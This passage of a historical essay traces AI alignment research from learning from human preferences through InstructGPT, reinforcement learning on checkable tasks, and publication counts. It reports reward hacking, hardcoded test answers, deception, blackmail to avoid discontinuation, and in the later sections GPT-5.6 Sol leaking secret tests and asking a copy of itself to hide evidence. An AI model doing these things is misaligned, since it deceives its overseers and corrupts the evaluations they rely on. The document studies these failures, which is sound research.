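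Some agents learned to satisfy the reward model without doing the task. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that people have to keep judging while the agent learns. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's blog post on the project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help judges see depth.

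Language came up at this stage only as a possible way of giving feedback. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) quotes a suggestion that people could tell an algorithm more in less time with language than by choosing between clips. Amodei, one of the researchers, cautioned in the same article that the results were limited to very simple environments.

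### GPT-2 and the copying problem, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI argued for moving from games to text. People will probably use language to explain complicated goals to machines, they reasoned, and earlier experiments with learned rewards had mostly stayed in simple simulations. They gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable values) four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles.

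The judge now read a text x and picked the best of four continuations. With four options on the screen, the time spent reading x yields more information. If the judge picks continuation b, the model's predicted probability for that choice is

P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y_0)) + exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2)) + exp(r(x, y_3))]

With two options, this is the 2017 formula, except that the model gives a whole text a single reward r rather than adding up rewards step by step, as in 2017.

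In 2017 the agents had started from random behaviour. GPT-2 could already write, and further training could damage that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted away from its original self:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y after x, π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9. For news articles the researchers set β to 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.7, on a scale where the rewards for the original model's texts have a standard deviation of 1. That is more than the gain from a summary that the reward model rates only slightly above average. For Reddit posts they set β to 0.03, which would make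 the penalty about 0.2.

The penalty keeps the model's output varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. It also defined part of the goal in the book tasks, where judges rated style and the researchers relied on it for coherence. When they removed the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks that scored well on the automatic reward but that no reader would like. The idea came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used similar constraints to generate music and dialogue.

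For the book tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. Judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description, and using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human choices. Judges preferred its summaries to ones that people had written for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but these figures overstated its skill. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent of the time for news, and its skill lay mostly in skipping greetings and other preamble. A rule that copied the first three sentences of the source did slightly better with the judges.

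Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told judges to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind by hand, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, and the original GPT-2 on 6 of each. Accuracy does not explain why judges preferred the copies to human writing, and the researchers suspected that some judges looked mainly for copied sentences because that is a quick way to check a summary. The reward model had learned what the judges rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted, much as the robot hand had learned to look as if it was grasping.

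The judgements were also noisy. Researchers picking the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, and agreement rates involving the hired judges were between 38 and 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random choices. In one run a programming mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently but was trained towards the worst possible rating. Judges had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, and the model soon wrote only those. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

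### Better summaries, 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the previous year's problems. They collected judgements in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to check. They also trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Judges then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they are not comparable with the 2019 figures, which are for choices among four.

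The models were smaller relatives of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Before any RL, the researchers trained them on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The reward model then learned from 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of one post, with the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j))

where y_i is the summary that the judge preferred, y_j is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The notation differs from 2017 but the function is the same. With rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73, as it was for the two Pong clips. The penalty for drift was also the same as in 2019, except that the model now had to stay close to the version that had learned from the Reddit summaries.

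Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained with feedback had learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points, but judges still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained with feedback about 65 per cent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although the researchers had trained them with feedback only on Reddit posts.

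The copying of 2019 had suggested that a model could exploit its reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues measured how far this could go. They trained a series of models against one reward model and allowed some to drift further than others. Judges preferred the summaries after a little optimisation, but with more, the predicted reward kept rising while the judges' ratings fell. Eventually, a higher predicted reward went with a worse summary. They noted that the same thing had happened with learned rewards in robotics.

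The researchers gave a longer-term reason for their work on summaries. A made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They were especially interested in tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, a problem that Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to address with recursive reward modeling.

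### InstructGPT, 2022

GPT-3 would often continue a request instead of answering it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as misalignment, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained versions of GPT-3 in three steps, using about 40 contractors:

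1. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set contained about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs with the loss of 2020. This set contained about 33,000 requests.
3. The model trained by RL against the reward model, with the penalty for drift, on about 31,000 further requests.

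Most requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. They asked for stories, answers, ideas and rewritten text, so the training covered far more than summaries.

Training with feedback made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that made their products less capable. They added a term to the objective, γ × ln π(x), that rewards the model for still assigning a high probability to ordinary text x from its original training data. This reversed most of the drop in test performance.

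Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result held for judges who had written none of the training data, and for requests that customers had originally sent to GPT-3, so it did not arise only because the people who trained the model also judged it. Imitating the answers that contractors wrote in step 1, which count as human feedback in the wider sense, was alone responsible for a large part of the gain.

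Ouyang and colleagues reported more modest results on other measures. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful ones, but more toxic answers when users asked for toxicity. It showed no improvement on tests for bias. The researchers had told the human judges to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and the model learned to hedge even on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when somebody fires a cannonball at it.

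The RL training took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. They claimed only to have aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves.

### What stayed the same

| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
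|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | People compare clips; reward model; RL | People pick the best of four texts; reward model; RL with drift penalty | People compare two texts; reward model; RL with drift penalty | People rank four to nine texts; reward model; RL with drift penalty and a term for ordinary text |
| RL algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| Authors from earlier experiments in the table | None | 3 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 20 |
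| System | Atari agents and simulated robots | GPT-2 | Smaller models in the style of GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Source of starting behaviour | Random | Text prediction, plus imitation of books for the style tasks | Text prediction, then imitation of Reddit summaries | Text prediction, then imitation of contractors' answers |
| Stated purpose | Give agents goals that nobody can write as a formula | The same for language, for both capability and safety | Better summaries, and preparation for misalignment in stronger systems | Make models follow users' intentions, and test alignment methods in a product |

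The three RL algorithms differ in how they keep each update from changing the agent too much, but researchers could swap one for another without altering the rest of the method. Only Christiano was an author on all four papers. Tom Brown and Amodei worked on the 2017 and 2019 experiments, and Leike, who worked on the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, was one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team.

The simulated robot in the 2017 experiment had to learn the backflip from nothing, so human choices were its only information about the task. GPT-2 had already learned a great deal about cheerful prose before the 2019 experiment, and the choices mostly determined which of its abilities it used. That probably explains why 5,000 choices were enough.

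The continuity of method supports dating the turn to experiment to 2017, at least at OpenAI. By June of that year a group had run an experiment, with misalignment as part of its stated reason, that later researchers could follow almost step by step. The systems changed in stages between 2019 and 2022, from GPT-2 on four narrow tasks to a general assistant for paying customers. GPT-3 appeared eight months after Ziegler and colleagues published, so it can't have started the work on language models, though Ouyang and colleagues needed it for theirs. ChatGPT came out eight months after the InstructGPT paper.

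Later accounts divide the method's history differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the work on language models, from 2019 to 2022, as a separate period, although it describes the 2019 paper as having "many striking similarities" to modern practice. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) starts an "era" later, after the summarisation work.

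### Does a shared method make a shared research programme?

People in unrelated fields can use the same algorithm, so a shared method does not establish a shared research programme. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modelling to research on ranking search results. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as that of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had trained much simpler agents from preferences in 2012 and 2014. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace a long and complicated history of optimising preferences, and distinguish costs, rewards and preferences, which reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to treat as the same thing. If a shared method were enough, alignment experiments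 could be dated to 2012 or even 1952.

The researchers' motives may also have differed. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted that RLHF had depended on alignment researchers. The commenter believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman was mainly interested in RL and had moved to language models because GPT-3 succeeded. The commenter thought he would then have adopted RLHF, or something equally good, without any alignment research. On this view, the 2017 and 2022 experiments share little beyond a technique, and the later one belongs to the history of products.

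This objection is right about the algorithm, but the case for continuity also has other support. The researchers gave related reasons for their work each time, before anybody knew that the method would be commercially valuable. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues argued that methods such as recursive reward modelling would need people and machines to communicate in language, and presented their work as a step towards those methods. They were applying an existing alignment agenda to a new system. The researchers also repeatedly found that a system could satisfy its judges without doing what the designers wanted, and in 2020 they changed their procedure because of what had gone wrong in 2019. Even Schulman does not fully fit the commenter's description, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016.

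Ouyang and colleagues described all four experiments as parts of one "broader research program". This is weaker evidence because the claim is retrospective, and researchers like their work to have a lineage. The claim also covers only one group, most of whom worked at one company. People who took up RLHF after GPT-3 from other parts of machine learning may have had no connection with the 2017 work, and for them the field could well have begun with language models.

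Ouyang and colleagues claimed a different break from the ones the usual dates suggest. They thought their 2022 work was new because it tested an alignment method on a system that customers were already using. They called earlier alignment research "rather abstract", and their examples included MIRI's theory, small artificial test problems, and also the language-model experiments of 2019 and 2020, which had used public collections of text.

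## What large language models added, and the return of reinforcement learning

Since the GPT-2 experiment came before GPT-3, the case for 2020 depends on what researchers could test. A deep RL agent of 2017 took in images of a game and returned joystick moves. A researcher could watch it play and see its score, but could not ask it questions. A large language model can respond to a medical question, a moral problem or an instruction, and a researcher can grade its answer. On this view, GPT-3 was the suitable test system that alignment researchers had been waiting for.

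### Tasks written in the prompt

In 2019, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 to predict text, then put each task in the prompt without updating the model's parameters. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100 (few-shot). A few-shot prompt for addition lists solved sums followed by an unsolved one.

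The GPT-3 researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see how much size mattered. It made a large difference in arithmetic. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of the three-digit additions and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half the two-digit sums right and under 10 per cent of every other kind. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

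Arithmetic is the most dramatic case, though. On most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and some tasks stayed out of reach. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word, and the seven smaller ones did no better than chance on a hard test of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers had already tried prompting with GPT-2 in 2019, when the model answered 4 per cent of the questions in one standard set. GPT-3 made this weak method usable, which was a smaller break than inventing it would have been.

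GPT-3 also wrote news stories that people struggled to tell from real ones. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 Americans a mixture of real and generated articles of roughly 200 words. The readers sorted them correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the generated articles came from a deliberately bad model, readers were right 86 per cent of the time. This was a problem for RLHF, which depends on people judging what a system produces, because GPT-3's text sounded right whether or not it was true.

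### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test for this problem and distinguished two causes of false answers. The first is that a model has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model that has learned the text better should make fewer such mistakes. The second is that some falsehoods are common in the training text because many people believe them, and a model that predicts text well will repeat them. Lin and colleagues called these imitative falsehoods and expected larger models to produce more of them.

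Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and threw out any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. Since a model could get full marks by never giving a definite answer, they also judged whether each answer was informative.

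| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The larger models were generally less truthful, as Lin and colleagues had expected. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters gave a true but useless answer about glass reflecting light, while the 175-billion-parameter version predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

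The researchers had chosen many questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so odd phrasing might have caused the larger models' errors. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia of the same form. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these versions. On the original questions, larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which had played no part in choosing the questions. This is fairly good evidence that imitation was the cause. The human baseline is much weaker, since it rests on one person who answered 250 questions with internet access, and the researchers marked all the answers themselves.

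Nobody could have run this experiment on a 2017 agent, such as one trained on Atari games, because it had picked up no human beliefs and could not state one. The general fault, a training objective that rewards something people do not want, had already turned up in games. The experiment did not strictly need GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, but GPT-3 came in a wide range of sizes to compare and was easy to reach. By 2021 hundreds of organisations were using it through OpenAI's API, a service for sending prompts to a model that runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI gave Lin and Evans, who were at Oxford, academic access. Outside researchers could now study how a model misbehaved without training one first.

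### Fourteen conversations and a comparison of training methods

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first tried a simple method that needed no further training. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations, 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of whatever the user typed. Then they gave seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, about 200 pairs of answers and measured how often each model favoured the better one. The pairs covered helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous group.

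The prompt raised the scores, especially those of larger models. It improved the harmlessness scores too, although the assistant doesn't refuse a dangerous request in any of the 14 conversations. The prompt also did little harm to the larger models' performance. On two programming tests the small models did worse with it, apparently because it confused them, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Askell and colleagues wrote the 200 pairs themselves and did not try to separate good behaviour from general ability, so part of the rise in scores with model size reflects general ability rather than alignment.

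They also collected about 6,000 judgements from contractors, who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. The Elo ratings calculated from these judgements rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed. The researchers thought the two largest models still differed in quality, but that the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to hurry, could no longer see the difference.

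A long prompt takes up room and computing time in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues looked for a way to build its effect into the model. They trained a copy to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is any ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The copy therefore learns to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. Training the copy on the text of the prompt would have a different effect. If C is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model prompted with the list predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list does not predict 64 without that context, although it would pick up the pattern quickly if a text began to count. The method worked nearly as well as the prompt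 itself, with contractors preferring the prompted model about 53 per cent of the time.

On TruthfulQA, larger models seemed more accurate than smaller ones after absorbing the prompt in this way, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' result. Askell and colleagues also found that a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples helped much more than their own, and they suspected that imitative falsehoods were not a hard alignment problem in themselves. The two groups could dispute this within months because both tested general models on the same public questions.

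A researcher in 2017 could not have tried the 14 conversations, because an Atari agent had no input for describing how it should behave. GPT-3 could not have taken the full prompt either, because it read at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 1,400 words. The models that Askell and colleagues used read four times as much. When the researchers cut the prompt to a single conversation, contractors seemed to like the results less. So this experiment depended on progress after 2020 as well as on GPT-3.

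In the other main experiment, they compared ways of teaching a model to tell good behaviour from bad:

- imitation learning: the model trains on good examples only
- binary discrimination: the model sees correct and incorrect examples and learns to tell them apart
- ranked preference modelling: the model learns to score examples from pairs drawn from a longer ranking, as the reward models for summaries did in 2020.

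Askell and colleagues used nine datasets. Three contained ranked examples, such as summaries ordered from better to worse. Six had two possible labels, such as whether code passes its tests or whether an act is morally acceptable. Preference modelling did much better than imitation on the ranked data, and the gap tended to widen as models grew. On the data with two labels, the methods performed similarly. These results were useful because the researchers considered human feedback complex and potentially costly, and wanted to keep it for goals that simpler methods could not reach.

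Researchers could have asked most of this question in 2017. The Atari agents of that year learned from ranked clips, and in 2018 researchers combined such clips with demonstrations in the same games. But they could not have taken the next step with Atari games. Askell and colleagues first trained their preference models on public judgements of text, such as votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. After that, a model needed fewer human comparisons to learn a new task. This was possible because the internet holds millions of judgements about text, while it has nothing comparable for games such as Qbert.

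Two of the three experiments needed a language model, and the third mainly became cheaper and broader with one. They came out 16 and 19 months after GPT-3, so the research that GPT-3 made possible dates from 2021. If GPT-3 caused a break, alignment researchers took more than a year to publish these parts of it.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer

From late 2024, the developers of leading language models trained them much more heavily with RL. Besides learning what people prefer, the models practised on tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts and is rewarded for those that pass. This training is closer to Atari than to InstructGPT in that the score comes from the environment rather than from human comparisons. Developers had never stopped using RL, but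 it had been only a small final stage in training InstructGPT.

Leike had worked on both the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT, and was at Anthropic when he described the change in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He wrote that it had not been obvious that developers could keep language models aligned while scaling up RL, because some of the feared failures involve systems that become agents, acquire their own goals and turn deceptive. The same worry had motivated the 2014 and 2016 agendas, but models trained only to predict text had made it seem less pressing.

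Several of the early models trained with a lot of RL worried him. He lists OpenAI's o1, which had high rates of deception in evaluations, its successor o3, which "lies a lot", and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exploited test cases. Most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. A model exploits test cases if, for example, a programmer asks for code that sorts any list, the tests check three lists, and the model writes a program that recognises those three and prints the stored answers. The program passes the tests but can't sort any other list. The office robot of 2016 did the same when it covered a mess to avoid seeing it.

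In 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he later decided had not aged well. At Anthropic, an AI auditor acts out a scenario with the model under test, such as an assistant on an illegal marketplace or an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A separate model grades the result. On this test Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored as much more aligned than the two Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. Leike credits simple methods. To stop models acting against their operators in blackmail-type scenarios, his colleagues added some examples to imitate, RL tasks and artificial data for the reward model, and the behaviour fell to nearly zero.

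This is one manager's account of his own company's products, and it ranks models without giving rates. Leike calls the audits very imperfect. Some models also detect that they are being tested. He thinks this had a minor effect on the results, and reports that Opus 4.5 became less prone to it, and less misaligned, after Anthropic removed training data that had encouraged it. His list of remedies is relevant to dating the turn because it applies imitation and reward modelling, from the language-model years, to a problem that earlier researchers had described in RL agents.

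### When cheating decides the score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into the problem as an outside evaluator in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR does this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure when the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole.

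METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

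A simplified example shows how much this affects the estimate. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 16 hours, and a model solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on two of ten tasks, and its horizon is well below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on eight, and its horizon is well above 16 hours. If METR excludes the six, the model succeeds on two of four, which puts its horizon at about 16 hours but leaves only four attempts as evidence. The real results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even more.

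| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

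The finding is limited as evidence about RL because METR tested the model but did not train it, so the result does not show which part of training produced the cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. Still, this is plainly the kind of behaviour that *Concrete Problems* had called reward hacking ten years earlier. It spoiled a few runs of Pong in the 2017 experiments, and by 2026 it was so frequent that an evaluator could not say whether a model could manage eleven hours of work or 270.

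Language models can also do things that no game-playing agent could. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that most of this behaviour was open and that OpenAI had chosen not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have become better at evading monitors.

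### A false start or a merger

Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the deep RL period's focus on training agents on games had been "a misstep", one that OpenAI had shared. In the interview, *AGI is still a decade away*, he said that everyone was doing it for a few years, but that he had never seen how games would lead to an AI that could do something like an accountant's work.

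Karpathy included his own work in the criticism. He had tried, in a project called Universe, to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing presses keys at random, which almost never completes a booking or fills in a form, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Karpathy thinks the idea came too early. He pointed out that people now train agents to use computers "on top of a large language model", which has already learned from text what a web page is for.

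This makes Karpathy's account weak support for the false-start reading. He thinks researchers took the steps in the wrong order, and that RL agents became useful once they were built on language models. He was also talking about AI as a whole, whereas the alignment researchers of 2017 used games to test human feedback, and their results did not depend on games leading to AGI. Human feedback also eased the problem that made Universe fail, because a judge can give credit for partial progress long before the agent finishes the task.

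Leike's account fits a merger better than a replacement, though he does not use the word "merger". When he was at DeepMind, the podcast host Lucas Perry introduced him as someone who worked on the safety and alignment of RL agents. In 2026 he was still working on that, but the agents were now language models. Scaling up RL had brought the old failure back. If language models had simply replaced the earlier line of work, alignment researchers would not need the vocabulary of 2016 to describe models of 2025 and 2026.

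The safety problems of reinforcement learning need not all carry over to language models. Safe exploration means keeping an agent from causing harm while it learns by trial and error, for example by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It probably matters less for a language model, which has learned about water and electricity from text before it takes its first action. Reward hacking matters more, because a system that understands how its tests work has more ways to get around them.

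A third view is that language models were the false start. Fortune (2025) reports a podcast host's remark that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, had called language models a "dead end". Sutton wants agents that keep learning from their own experience, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. If Sutton is right, historians may one day see the turn to language models as a detour. Nothing leading developers did up to 2026 supports that view, since they were adding RL to language models rather than abandoning them.

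The merger reading looks strongest to me, though for alignment research it rests mostly on one researcher's account and one evaluator's results. If the test is which systems researchers study, the turn to language models still holds under this reading, because researchers still study them. If the test is how those systems learn, the years from 2020 to 2024 look like an interval in which they learned mostly through prediction, and late 2024 needs its own entry.

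## What counts of publications show

An agenda or an experiment can show when a new kind of work first appeared, but finding when it became the majority requires counting publications. Several groups have counted publications on AI safety, a wider subject than alignment that also includes, for example, stopping people from fooling an image classifier with doctored photographs. The counts grow from 2015, 2016 or 2017, and surge between 2023 and 2024. The dates differ mostly because each group collected different material. Only two of the counts have a category for anything like agent foundations.

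### Growth from 2015, 2016 and 2017

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. They wrote 13 queries on different topics and adjusted them until about 90 per cent of the results looked relevant. Research activity rose strongly from 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems*, and work on interpretability contributed most.

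The queries use phrases such as "adversarial examples", "explainable" and "AI ethics". None covers decision theory, logical uncertainty or most of the other mathematical topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda. The most common keywords in the collection include decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, which are general engineering tools. Juric and colleagues thought that applications in areas such as transport and medicine drove most of the growth. They also warned that much interesting work never reached peer review, and noted that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. The year 2015 may therefore mark when machine learning became useful enough for many people to worry about its reliability, but the counts are poor evidence about researchers who were proving theorems.

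In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters of papers that cite each other instead of relying on phrases alone. The clusters came from a map of science maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they worked. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, read samples of titles and abstracts, and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers. They estimated that safety made up less than 1 per cent of AI research.

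| Area | Papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (making systems hard to fool or break) | 6,154 | Almost nothing before 2014, then a take-off around 2017 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning (including learning from human feedback) | 4,039 | Steadier, with many papers already in the early 2010s |

The 2017 experiments on Atari games were a form of reward learning, so any sudden change they set off should be visible in this area. Reward learning grew less explosively than the other two areas. But much of the work was about robots that learn by watching people, and Toner and Acharya thought it an awkward fit with safety. They also warned that some reward learning with deep RL might have ended up in a general deep RL cluster, which they did not count. For the cluster closest to human feedback, they give two estimates of the share of relevant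 papers, 81 per cent in their main table and 56 per cent in their appendix.

They found by accident a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, which had grown steadily since 2010. *Concrete Problems* was the cluster's second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Because the works around it were by futurists and philosophers, many papers that cited it until about 2021 probably discussed AI risk in general and did not report the experiments it had called for.

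The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the same centre, published a broader count in *The state of global AI safety research*. It counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2 per cent of AI research, and annual output roughly quadrupled over the period. The count includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Because it starts in 2017, it cannot show whether anything changed in 2016.

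For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", finishing on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential work, and kept 383 after reading. Publications had increased since 2016, and they assumed that deep learning was part of the reason, but their chart begins only in 2015.

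The largest group of the 383 papers developed algorithms and tested them. About 10 per cent presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment. Of the eight kinds of risk that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh identified, the least studied was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or modify their own code. Both problems were central to MIRI's programme. These totals cover the whole period, so they do not show when theory lost ground in peer-reviewed journals and conferences, if it ever led there.

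Safety research grew quickly in the late 2010s in all four counts, but growth alone does not show a turn from theory to experiment, because most of the new papers came from researchers who had never done theory-first work. The counts suggest that experimental research on related problems was expanding just as Amodei and colleagues called for experiments.

### Theory papers at ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

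In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its title or abstract. Their figures on theory are in an appendix.

Silva and Oduro gave each title and abstract to a language model, which assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass, with longer instructions, removed papers in which safety was only a side issue and sorted the rest by topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The share on agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and Silva and Oduro wrote that this group "almost disappeared".

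The percentages suggest that researchers gave up on theory, but the numbers of papers do not.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
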